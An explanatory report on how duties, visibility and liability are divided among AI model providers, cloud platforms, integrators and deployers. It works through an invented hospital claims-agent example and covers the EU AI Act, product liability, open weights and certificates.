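# What AI providers owe when others run their systems: certification, deployer checks and monitoring tools

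## Who builds, who runs and who can see what

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train AI models and sell access to them, and hospitals, banks, government departments and software firms use those models. One way to divide responsibility is between the provider, which builds an AI system and makes it available to others, and the deployer, which runs the system under its own authority. Under this split, the provider tests the system, documents what it is fit for, checks who will run it and supplies the means to oversee it. The deployer is responsible for how the system is used.

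The 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, compares responsibility for AI with responsibility for cars, where manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet government safety standards and drivers separately have to pass a test. The comparison is rough, because a carmaker has little to do with a car once somebody drives it away, while an AI provider often runs the model itself every time a customer uses it. How much a provider can see and do after the sale depends on how it delivers the model and how many companies stand between it and the user.

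### The claims agent

Imagine a US hospital group whose billing office sends thousands of claims a week to insurers. The group buys a claims agent from a software company and runs it on its own servers. The agent reads a patient's record, works out the billing codes, fills in the claim and sends it to the insurer. When the insurer rejects a claim, the agent drafts an appeal.

The software company rents the AI model inside its product from a provider through a cloud platform, a service on which a large computing company such as Amazon or Microsoft offers AI models to its customers. The account with the cloud platform is in the software company's name. The software company is therefore an integrator, a company that builds a product on a provider's model and offers it to deployers or end users. The hospital group is the deployer. The billing clerk who hands the agent the day's list and reads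 what comes back is the end user. Patients and insurers are affected by the results but don't run anything, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls people in that position recipients. These terms vary between sources. In that paper "deployer" means the software company and "user" means the hospital group, and the EU's AI Act has its own legal definitions.

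The model is the trained component, which here takes in text or images and produces text. The system is the model plus everything the product needs around it, such as instructions, connections to data, screens and filters. An agent is a system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, often over many steps.

The difference between the model and the agent matters a good deal for who can see and stop what, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the two interact. The model receives the clerk's task along with the software company's list of tools, such as "fetch patient record" and "submit claim", and the inputs each one takes. It replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, but it never opens a record or submits a claim itself. The agent program on the hospital's server reads the request, fetches the record, and sends it back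 to the model with the conversation so far. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

So whoever configures the program decides what the agent can actually do. The software company might let "submit claim" go straight to the insurer, or the hospital group might hold every claim above $10,000 until the clerk approves it. The loop also determines what travels. Each round sends the fetched record to whichever company runs the model, which therefore receives the patient's diagnosis, the tool requests and the results that the program reports. It does not receive the program's code, and it has only the program's word for what happened afterwards. (Anthropic also offers a few tools that it runs on its own servers, web search and code execution among them. With those it carries out the action itself.)

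According to Reed and colleagues, the human user sets an agent's goal, but the agent has "solution autonomy", meaning that it works out the means. This is why a record of its actions is worth having. A clerk who types "clear the rejected claims from March" has not said which records to open or what to argue in the appeals, and may not find out what the agent chose unless somebody keeps a log.

A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, and the claims agent has several, controlled by different organisations. The provider trained the model to refuse certain requests. The company that runs the model may add a classifier, an automated system that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and suspicious. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers configure further filters for harmful content and personal data. The software company designs the program's permissions,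 approval steps and logs, and the hospital group configures them.

### Three forms of delivery

A provider can run the model itself, have a cloud company run it, or give the deployer the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

If the software company bought directly from the provider, its requests would go to machines the provider controls. The provider would receive every prompt and output, but would not necessarily store them or have a person read them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a default of no stored conversations for most models, 30 days of storage for a group that includes Claude Fable 5, and up to two years for sessions that Anthropic's automated safety systems flag. Both companies grant some customers zero data retention, which means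 that, with some exceptions, the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request. Both also sign agreements for health data under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, so a hospital group could buy directly too. The provider keeps the weights private, decides when to update the model and can close an account.

When a model runs on a cloud platform, its provider may see nothing of how it is used. A provider that offers a model on Amazon Bedrock delivers it to AWS, which copies it into accounts that only AWS owns and operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, providers therefore have no access to logs, prompts or outputs. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for the OpenAI models it runs on Azure. The cloud company monitors use instead. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may check for violations automatically, write to the account holder with questions,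 and suspend access if the account holder breaks the rules or doesn't answer. In the invented case, the software company receives those questions, and the hospital group may not learn of them until its billing agent stops working.

The provider keeps some influence by setting conditions. Customers can use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they let AWS store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have people review them. Anthropic requires this review, but AWS carries it out and does not pass the content on. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, whichever setting the customer chooses. The software company's choice of model therefore determines whether Amazon's reviewers may read patients' diagnoses, and the hospital group will only know if somebody tells it. These terms can also change. An earlier version of AWS's documentation described a mode for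 sharing data with providers, which customers needed for access to certain models. AWS now labels that mode legacy and shares no content with providers.

In the third form, the deployer runs the model on its own hardware. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, a practice known as open weights. *Responsibility follows control* points out that once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw every copy, monitor use, or ensure that the safeguards stay in place. Another team can train the model further and change how it behaves. If the hospital group ran such a model, no prompt would need to leave its network, and nobody outside could switch the agent off.

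A provider can end up in much the same position without publishing anything. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's usage policies, which rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys its models, it has no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but at a hearing in the parallel case the government's lawyer did not dispute that the company cannot alter Claude on government systems, according to S&P Global. He was worried that Anthropic might manipulate future updates. That concern is reasonable, since new versions are the only thing such a customer still gets from the provider.

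The powers are divided roughly as follows under the terms that applied in autumn 2026. "Agent's operator" means whoever runs the agent program, here the hospital group.

| Who can... | Provider's own hosted service | Cloud platform that runs the model itself (e.g. Bedrock) | Weights on the deployer's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| read prompts and outputs | The agent's operator; the provider, within its retention rules | The agent's operator; the cloud company, where model and settings allow; not the provider | The deployer |
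| change safeguards | The provider (training, classifiers); integrator and deployer (permissions, approvals) | The provider (training, before delivery); the cloud company (abuse detection); its customer (filters); integrator and deployer (permissions, approvals) | The deployer, including those trained into the model |
| see the agent's actions | The agent's operator, in full if it keeps logs; the provider, only tool requests and reported results | The agent's operator, in full if it keeps logs; the cloud company, only tool requests and reported results, where it can read them | The deployer, if it keeps logs |
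| update the model | The provider | The cloud company, with a version that the provider delivers | The deployer, if it installs a new version |
| stop it | The provider, by cutting access; the agent's operator, by switching off the program | The cloud company, by suspending access; the agent's operator, by switching off the program | The deployer |

A cloud company may bill for a model that another company runs, so the name on the bill does not settle which column applies. Amazon's customers can buy Claude in two ways. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the other offering, in which AWS handles login and billing while Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts. Anthropic does not offer HIPAA readiness on this second offering. It sends customers who need it, such as a software company that sells to hospitals, to Bedrock, along with those who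 want AWS to be the sole processor of their data. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a third arrangement, in which Anthropic operates the model even where the hardware is Microsoft's, and reviews the content that its own safety systems flag.

The provider can also run the agent loop itself. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which the customer defines the agent and can steer or interrupt it, while Anthropic runs the loop and stores the event history on its servers. The log covers every model call, tool call and result, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. The provider therefore sees far more of an agent's behaviour than it would from model traffic alone. However, the hospital group could not use the service for patient records, because Anthropic's HIPAA agreements do not cover it.

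How much of an AI system the deployer runs depends on the arrangement. With a hosted service, the provider runs the model and the deployer runs the application. On Bedrock, a third company runs the model. With managed agents, the provider runs nearly everything, and the deployer can only change the settings and interrupt the agent. The deployer runs the whole system only when the model's weights are on its own hardware.

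### What the parties know, and the provider's tasks

Knowledge is also scattered along the chain, which adds to the problems of visibility and control. Reed and colleagues, legal scholars whose project Microsoft funded, write that the developer understands its model's limitations and known failure modes but not how anyone will use it. The integrator adapts the model to the setting where harm would occur, and is often smaller and less technically capable. The professional user understands its own purposes best but may not know about failure modes that others found earlier.

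Commercial secrecy explains some of this, but nobody has noticed some of the risks, and others arise only when separately built parts are combined. Suppose the provider knows that its model sometimes invents a reference number when a document lacks one, and the software company knows that its program drops empty fields from patient records to save space. Neither company is alarmed by what it knows, but the combination could result in insurers receiving false authorisation numbers. The clerk would be the first person with a chance to notice.

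In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that developers need to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers need to report refinements and actual effects back to developers. A provider that wants to hand over a system and still vouch for it has seven tasks, in roughly this order.

1. Divide the duties. Before the claims agent goes live, the provider, the cloud company, the software company and the hospital group need to settle who tests what, who keeps the logs and who bears the loss when a wrong claim goes out.
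2. Certify the system. Certification is a documented finding, by the provider or an outside body, that a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions of use. "Accurate on outpatient claims, with a clerk approving each one" would be such a finding, and it would lapse if the hospital group dropped the clerk.
3. Verify the deployer, which means checking its identity, purpose and security controls before and during access.
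4. Trace the users behind intermediaries. The cloud company has an account for the software company, and the provider may have only the cloud company. Someone has to be able to find the hospital group.
5. Supply tools for oversight, such as logs the billing office can read, permission settings, alerts and a way to halt the agent halfway through a batch.
6. Detect misuse. A clerk might use the agent to bill for treatments that no patient received, and the evidence would sit in prompts and records that the provider may have no right or means to read.
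7. Respond when something goes wrong, by warning the deployer, suspending access or reporting to the authorities. Suspending the software company's account would stop the fraudulent clerk, along with the billing of every other hospital that bought the same product.

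## Dividing duties and liability between provider and deployer

Four organisations supply or run the billing agent: the model provider, the cloud company, the software company and the hospital group. Each can plausibly claim that an awkward task belongs to one of the others, so it helps to have a rule for assigning tasks before anything goes wrong. Legal scholars have proposed several tests, which agree surprisingly often, but some duties don't fit them neatly.

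### Tests for placing a duty

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses four tests to assign duties. Under the control test, a duty belongs to whoever can change the relevant part of the system. Under the foreseeability test, it belongs to whoever could reasonably have predicted the harm and prevented it. Under the benefit test, companies that earn or save money through AI should carry a matching share of the burden, much as polluters pay for cleaning up. Under the capability test, a duty belongs to whoever has the skills, money and technical access to carry it out.

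Reed and colleagues rely on a stricter test from earlier legal work, which says it makes sense to hold an organisation responsible for a risk only if it has both knowledge and control at the same time. Knowledge means what the organisation actually knows, while foreseeability also includes what it should have worked out.

For four duties in the claims case, the tests come out like this:

| Duty | Control | Knowledge and foreseeability | Benefit | Capability |
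|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model inventing reference numbers | Provider, through training | Provider, which tests the model on many tasks | Provider, which sells the model | Provider |
| Pass complete patient records to the model | Software company, which wrote the program | Software company | Software company, which sells the product | Software company |
| Decide which claims a clerk must approve | Hospital group | Hospital group, which knows its patients, insurers and past errors | Hospital group, which saves staff time | Hospital group |
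| Check that the agent still works after a model update | Provider, which issues the update | Hospital group, which sees the rejected claims | All three | Software company, which has the engineers |

The benefit test does little to distinguish the parties, because everyone in the chain benefits from the agent. The other tests give a clear answer for the invented reference numbers, the patient records and the approvals, but they conflict over the update.

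Suppose the provider retires the model version the agent uses, and the new version picks a different billing code for a common outpatient visit. The provider doesn't see what insurers do with the claims. The hospital group sees rejections three weeks later but can't tell whether the model, the program or the insurer caused them. The software company could compare the two versions, but to do that properly it needs the hospital group's past claims with known outcomes.

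It makes sense to split the duty among the provider, the software company and the hospital group. The provider announces the change and keeps the old version running for a while. The software company runs both versions on the same set of past claims, and the hospital group supplies those claims and decides whether to switch. Each then handles the part it knows about and controls. However, all three have to coordinate over every update, and the arrangement fails if the provider gives only a week's notice.

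Teichmann writes that under the four principles no organisation takes on tasks beyond its reach and none can evade responsibility. That seems too optimistic, because the principles have no fixed order of priority and a company that wants to avoid a duty can choose whichever principle favours it. The knowledge-and-control test, if taken literally, leaves nobody responsible when one company has the knowledge and another has the control. Reed and colleagues don't apply it that literally. They would keep the deployer primarily responsible and add obligations for its suppliers, according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

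The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, splits one duty in roughly this way. It bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images. An advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator to draw sofas therefore doesn't break the ban, although the generator's provider may.

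### The case for a division, and the case against

The main argument for letting deployers run AI systems is that they know where the systems will operate. Teichmann gives the example of a hospital that can check an AI diagnostic tool against its own patients' data and set rules for its use. The model's provider can't do that for every customer. Nor can anybody finish the risk assessment before the sale, because some of an agent's risks appear only after somebody has combined a model with particular tools in a particular workplace (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

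Deployers are also easier to hold to account. A hospital, for example, has a licence, a regulator and patients who know its name. Reed and colleagues argue that from a regulator's point of view, the regulated firm has to be primarily responsible because it governs the service in which the AI acts, even though it can't control everything the AI does. Teichmann warns that if the law put every duty on providers, deployers might use AI recklessly on the grounds that the provider had certified it. For instance, a billing manager who faces no consequences for wrong claims has little reason to pay clerks to read them.

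Another argument is that making a provider answer for every use of its models would give it more power over deployers, because it would want to watch and approve every use. It would end up setting the approval thresholds and choosing which appeals to file for thousands of hospitals, and perhaps deciding the same appeals for their insurers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) raise a milder version of this worry in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They write that making the original developers legally responsible for dealing with what others do to their models could entrench those developers' power, push them to forbid modifications outright and lead them to store chat logs for long periods.

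Dividing duties between provider and deployer is worthwhile because it keeps the provider from making everyday decisions, but it doesn't disperse much power. Thousands of hospitals that each run their own agent on one company's model still depend on that company's prices, updates and refusals.

The division is open to objection because many deployers can't carry out their share of the duties. Deployers include rural clinics with one part-time IT contractor as well as the Pentagon. Reed and colleagues conclude that current regulation leaves deployers liable for risks they can neither understand nor control, since those risks often originate with their suppliers.

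Larger organisations may also have trouble. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Italian universities and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns the AI Act's technical requirements into a checklist for a recruitment system built on another company's model. The team explains that the company that builds the finished system is legally responsible for it, but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's provider. The organisation that uses the system may then struggle to oversee it. Because the recruitment system was hypothetical, the exercise shows where information could go missing but not how often it does. Still, a small clinic is unlikely to do better than a bank with its own compliance department.

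Defenders of the division can answer that less capable organisations should have fewer duties. Teichmann suggests that a small company adapting an open model for a niche use might document the model's limits and test that one use, while the original provider fixes flaws in the model. A harsher answer is that an organisation that can't oversee a system shouldn't run it, a principle hospitals already accept for surgery. But that rule would limit AI to organisations that can afford specialists, unless providers supply oversight tools that non-specialists can use.

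The objection about contracts is harder to answer because providers usually write the terms and can use them to pass on risks that only they can reduce. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, US software companies have in some settings shifted risk management onto their users, which undermines risk management when users lack practical control.

Regulators can strengthen the buyer's position. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource their IT to make sure suppliers disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and open their data and premises to inspection. Reed and colleagues report that this gave suppliers a reason to offer financial firms special terms. They expect AI providers to resist similar promises about agents, because an agent's unwanted actions are hard to predict. The providers' reluctance is understandable, but their customers are even less able to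 predict those actions.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts this division into law. Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the claims chain, the model company would be the provider of a general-purpose model. The software company, ordinarily called an integrator, would also be a provider because it supplies the finished system. The hospital group would be the deployer.

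Suppose a hospital group in Lyon buys the same agent. The Act covers foreign companies that sell into the EU, but most of its demands apply only to high-risk systems, which it identifies largely by intended use. Annex III lists eight areas of use, such as recruitment and education. The high-risk category also covers safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Preparing insurance claims probably falls outside both groups, but Annex III does list sorting emergency patients by urgency.

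Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, feed in relevant data, monitor performance and keep logs. The deployer must also suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties to take care, whose content depends on the setting, while the duty to suspend is absolute.

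Under Article 25, a deployer or integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the Lyon emergency department starts using the billing agent to rank incoming patients, the hospital group has changed the agent's purpose and takes on a provider's duties, including a conformity assessment, which it has probably never carried out.

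Under the version of Article 25(2) that the Omnibus introduced, the software company has to help. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But the duty disappears if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The software company can therefore leave the hospital group to do the work alone by including one clear sentence in the manual. This is fair to a company that never wanted its billing product used in an emergency ward, but the hospital group still needs the information.

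A disclaimer won't always keep the original system out of the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues cite draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under these, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if the rest of the material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company that advertises its agent with pictures of an emergency ward can't rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service.

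The model company also has obligations under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The rule exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. The parties still have to negotiate the details, and a start-up will get less favourable terms than a bank.

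Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, can make the fine-tuner the provider of a new model. Teichmann treats the point at which this happens as one of the Act's main grey areas. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set a rough threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A fine-tuner whose extra training uses more than that becomes a provider, though hardly any hospital or software company will come near it.

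Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial online guide that shares the law's title, gives these dates for the amended Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026:

| Date | What begins to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None, as the bans are new |
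| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

Until December 2027, the Lyon hospital group could turn its billing agent into a triage tool without taking on a provider's high-risk duties under the AI Act. Data protection law would still apply, and medical device law probably would too. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are already in force, and providers and deployers already have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus softened that duty, they had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI.

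### Regulating the companies that modify models

The AI Act puts duties on the original developer and the companies further down the chain. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, examine whether a regulator should do so. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model through fine-tuning, scaffolding (software built around a model, for instance to make it an agent) or other techniques. This definition covers the software company in the claims case but not a hospital that uses the finished product unmodified.

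Such companies can raise risk, even without meaning to, by making a model more capable or weakening its safeguards. If the software company fine-tunes the model on successful appeal letters, the model might write better appeals but also become more likely to make up supporting evidence.

One option is to regulate downstream developers directly, so that a regulator could act against whoever made a dangerous change to a model. Williams and colleagues worry about how many developers this would cover, from individuals to large corporations all over the world. Compliance costs weigh most heavily on the small ones. Many also lack the access to the underlying model needed to find the risks they have created.

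Another option is to make the original developers manage the risks of downstream modifications. They could test which modifications are dangerous, limit fine-tuning, vet customers before allowing it, and leave a safety margin for changes that others are likely to make. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several developers already claim to do. But it may leave the regulator unable to act against a downstream company that gets round the controls, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do. Governments could instead pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

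The paper recommends that governments first publish voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. When they regulate original developers, they should require them to address the risks from later modifications. They should then watch for harm from modified models and be ready to put direct duties on a small group of downstream developers. A company would fall into that group only if it modified a model that the law already covered, and either knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. The company would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or had been dealt with.

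This is a reasonable way to keep thousands of harmless products out of a licensing scheme, but it has two weak points. Waiting for evidence of harm works for frequent, small errors, such as wrong billing codes, but much less well for rare disasters. The proposal also focuses heavily on safeguards inside the model, although much of the damage an agent can do comes from the permissions the integrator gives it. A company could let an agent submit claims without approval while leaving all the model's safeguards intact. The criterion about other reasons for concern might cover some of these companies, but only if they first judged their own products dangerous. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria would be hard to write into law and that general criteria leave this judgement to the company.

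### Who decides what the system may do

Providers usually also decide which uses are acceptable, through usage policies that customers accept when they sign up. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was about what happens when a government customer won't accept those policies.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, without the company's two exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It went further than taking its business elsewhere by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also steers defence contractors away from the company's models. The court cases concern whether the government could lawfully do this, a narrower question than who should set the limits.

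Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human involved. A provider has better evidence of its models' reliability than most customers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. "Lawful" surveillance therefore includes more than it did when people had to compile those profiles by hand. Anthropic could add that no supplier has to sell its product for a purpose it objects to.

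Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, that existing law and military policy already covered both, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military decisions. The accountability argument is serious because commanders and ministers, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to Congress, the courts and eventually the voters. Usage policies are also unclear in borderline cases, and an officer under attack can hardly wait for a supplier's opinion on whether a missile-defence system counts as an autonomous weapon.

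Under the knowledge test, Anthropic has the stronger case on weapons, at least for now. A provider that knows its model is unfit for a task should say so, just as a crane manufacturer states a maximum load, and should be able to refuse the sale. The objection to surveillance is mainly about what a state may do to its citizens and only partly about whether the model works. Legislators should settle that question. A clause in a supply contract is a poor substitute for a statute, not least because the next supplier can leave it out, but until there is a statute it may be the only limit available.

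Such a clause is also hard to enforce. Anthropic says it can't see or stop what the Pentagon does with a model after deployment, so its two exceptions would have depended on the Pentagon's good faith. A provider's limits have more force in civilian use in the EU, because Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use. The Act does not cover military systems.

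### Contracts, product liability and false claims

When a system causes a loss, who pays depends largely on contracts. In a disclaimer, the seller declines to promise certain things, such as accurate output. A liability cap limits how much the seller pays when the seller is at fault, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses.

Suppose the claims agent puts the wrong code on 4,000 claims, and insurers demand $2 million back from the hospital group. The contract caps the software company's liability at a year's fees, or $150,000. The hospital group bears at least $1.85 million, even if the software company's faulty programming caused the errors. If the hospital group also signed an indemnity, it pays when an insurer sues the software company directly. Williams and colleagues note that an indemnity can favour either side. A national hospital chain might get one from the software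 company, but a single clinic probably wouldn't.

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. An injured patient can still sue under tort law, the general law on compensation for harm, which requires people and companies to take reasonable care. But Williams and colleagues point out that claimants know far less than developers about how a model works, which makes it hard to prove that somebody was careless and that this caused the harm.

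The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes part of this easier. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers reach through the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Where technical complexity makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

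The directive makes manufacturers liable, including the manufacturer of a defective component. If a triage agent wrongly sends a patient home because of a flaw in the model, the patient may be able to claim against both the software company and the model's provider. Neither company can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. A deployer isn't liable under the directive merely for using a product, though it may be under national negligence or medical law. But a deployer that substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and puts the result into service counts as a manufacturer.

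The directive would not help the hospital group with its $2 million, because it provides compensation for individuals who suffer death, injury, or damage to private property or data. Contracts and national law govern businesses' financial losses. Teichmann also discusses a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

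In the United States, an older law, the False Claims Act, closely fits the case of the claims agent. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A hospital group could therefore be liable, even if it didn't intend to cheat, if it let an agent bill Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, and ignored signs that the claims were wrong. The software company could also be liable for causing the false claims.

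The US government has used this law against a software supplier. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which makes electronic health records software, paid $155 million to settle allegations that it had obtained certification by misrepresenting what its product could do. According to the Department of Justice, the software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a full database, but the company had typed in only the 16 codes that the certification test required. Doctors who relied on the certification then claimed federal incentive payments they weren't entitled to, and the government treated the supplier as the cause of those false claims. No court ruled on the allegations, and the software was not an AI agent, but the same reasoning would apply easily to a provider that overstated an AI agent's accuracy.

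### When the weights are open

Much of what a provider can do to help or control a deployer depends on the provider still running the model, or at least deciding who gets it. Williams and colleagues consider many possible duties on original developers impractical for open models, and vetting customers is an obvious example. If the Lyon hospital group builds its own triage agent on such a model, it does both the integrator's and the deployer's work, and under the AI Act it becomes the system's provider. It also has to maintain the safeguards, and nobody outside will tell it if they stop working.

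In return, the hospital gets privacy and independence from suppliers. Teichmann notes that a deployer may also be better able to inspect an open model than one it can access only through a provider's service.

EU law ties a provider's duties partly to how much control it keeps over its system. According to Teichmann, the AI Act relaxes certain duties for open-source models because it would be impractical to hold a provider to them after it has given up control. This relief doesn't extend to models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The European Parliament and Council drew a similar line in the ban on intimate images. A provider that keeps control, for instance by offering the system through a website, may have to follow up and report misuse. If someone gets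 around the safeguards, the corrective measures expected of other providers depend on what is reasonable given how they released the system.

Providers of open models give up control by choice, so if duties depended on control alone, a company could shed most of them by publishing the weights. Under the foreseeability test, it would still have duties, because anyone who publishes a capable model can predict that some people will strip out its safeguards. That is a reason for heavier duties before release, while the provider can still decide not to publish. One suitable standard would require the provider to show that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed. Williams and colleagues propose this standard for a different purpose, which is to exempt downstream developers when the original developer has met it. A model that drafts billing appeals might pass easily,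 but one that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities might fail, which would give the provider good reason not to publish the weights.

The revised Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. However, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the whole product, including the part it downloaded. For example, if a software company sells a triage agent based on a model published by a volunteer group, an injured patient can claim against the company, which cannot recover the money from the group.

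## Certifying a system before it is handed over

Before the hospital group uses the claims agent, it needs reason to believe that the agent files claims correctly. The software company advertises "97% accurate" on its website without saying which claims it tested, which version of the model it used, or whether a clerk was fixing mistakes along the way. A certificate has to state those conditions and make clear when they no longer hold.

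### What goes into a certificate

A certificate should first list the exact version of everything that affects the output. The model's name isn't enough, because a provider may update a model under the same name, and the software company may rewrite its instructions to the model every few weeks. The certificate should then list the uses tested and the safeguards that were on during the test. If a clerk read every expensive claim during the test, the result describes the agent and the clerk together, so it doesn't show how well the agent works alone.

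The deployer also needs to know what it may change, because every hospital will want to change something. It needs to know where the agent is known to fail, so that clerks can check those places first. The certificate also needs an expiry date and a list of events that void it sooner. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because models, software and users' behaviour keep changing. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

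A short certificate for the claims agent might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claims agent 4.2, with the model version of 14 August 2026 and instruction file 31 |
| Tested uses | Coding and submitting outpatient claims in English; drafting appeals. Nobody tested inpatient claims. |
| Results | Correct code on 97.1% of 3,000 past claims from two hospital groups; no invented authorisation numbers |
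| Safeguards assumed on | A clerk approves every appeal and every claim above $10,000. The program blocks claims with an empty authorisation field. |
| Permitted changes | Adding insurers, editing letter templates, lowering the $10,000 threshold. Not permitted: fine-tuning, new tools, a higher threshold. |
| Known failures | Often picks the wrong code for video consultations; misreads handwritten notes |
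| Tester | The software company; an outside firm repeated 300 of the 3,000 tests |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, because new US procedure codes take effect on 1 January |
| Void earlier if | The model version or instruction file changes, a listed safeguard is off for more than a day, or insurers reject more than 6% of claims for two weeks running |

The agent may still invent authorisation numbers even though the test found none. If it invented a number in one of every 1,000 claims, a test of 3,000 claims would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. A hospital group that sends 5,000 claims a week could therefore still have five invented numbers a week. It would also have about 145 wrong codes a week, and it can only judge whether that is acceptable if it knows how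 often its clerks pick the wrong code.

No single company could write the whole certificate, since each knows only its own part of the system. Each will also know about only some of the events that void the certificate. The software company will know when it has changed the instruction file, and the hospital group will know when a clerk has left, so each has to tell the other.

### Self-assessment, the EU procedure and ISO certificates

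The cheapest way to get a certificate is for the provider to test its own system and publish the results. The provider has better access to the system than anyone else and knows best where it tends to break, but it also chooses the tests and what to publish. OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outside testers.

An honest company can also test the wrong thing. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as though a user were asking a question. The claims agent might pass every such test and still submit the same claim twice because the insurer's website was slow.

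For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, the provider carries out the "conformity assessment" required by Article 43 itself, without an outside inspector. If the Lyon hospital group turned its billing agent into a triage tool, it would, as the provider, check that its quality management meets the Act's requirements. It would also compare its technical documentation with the Act's rules on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the system.

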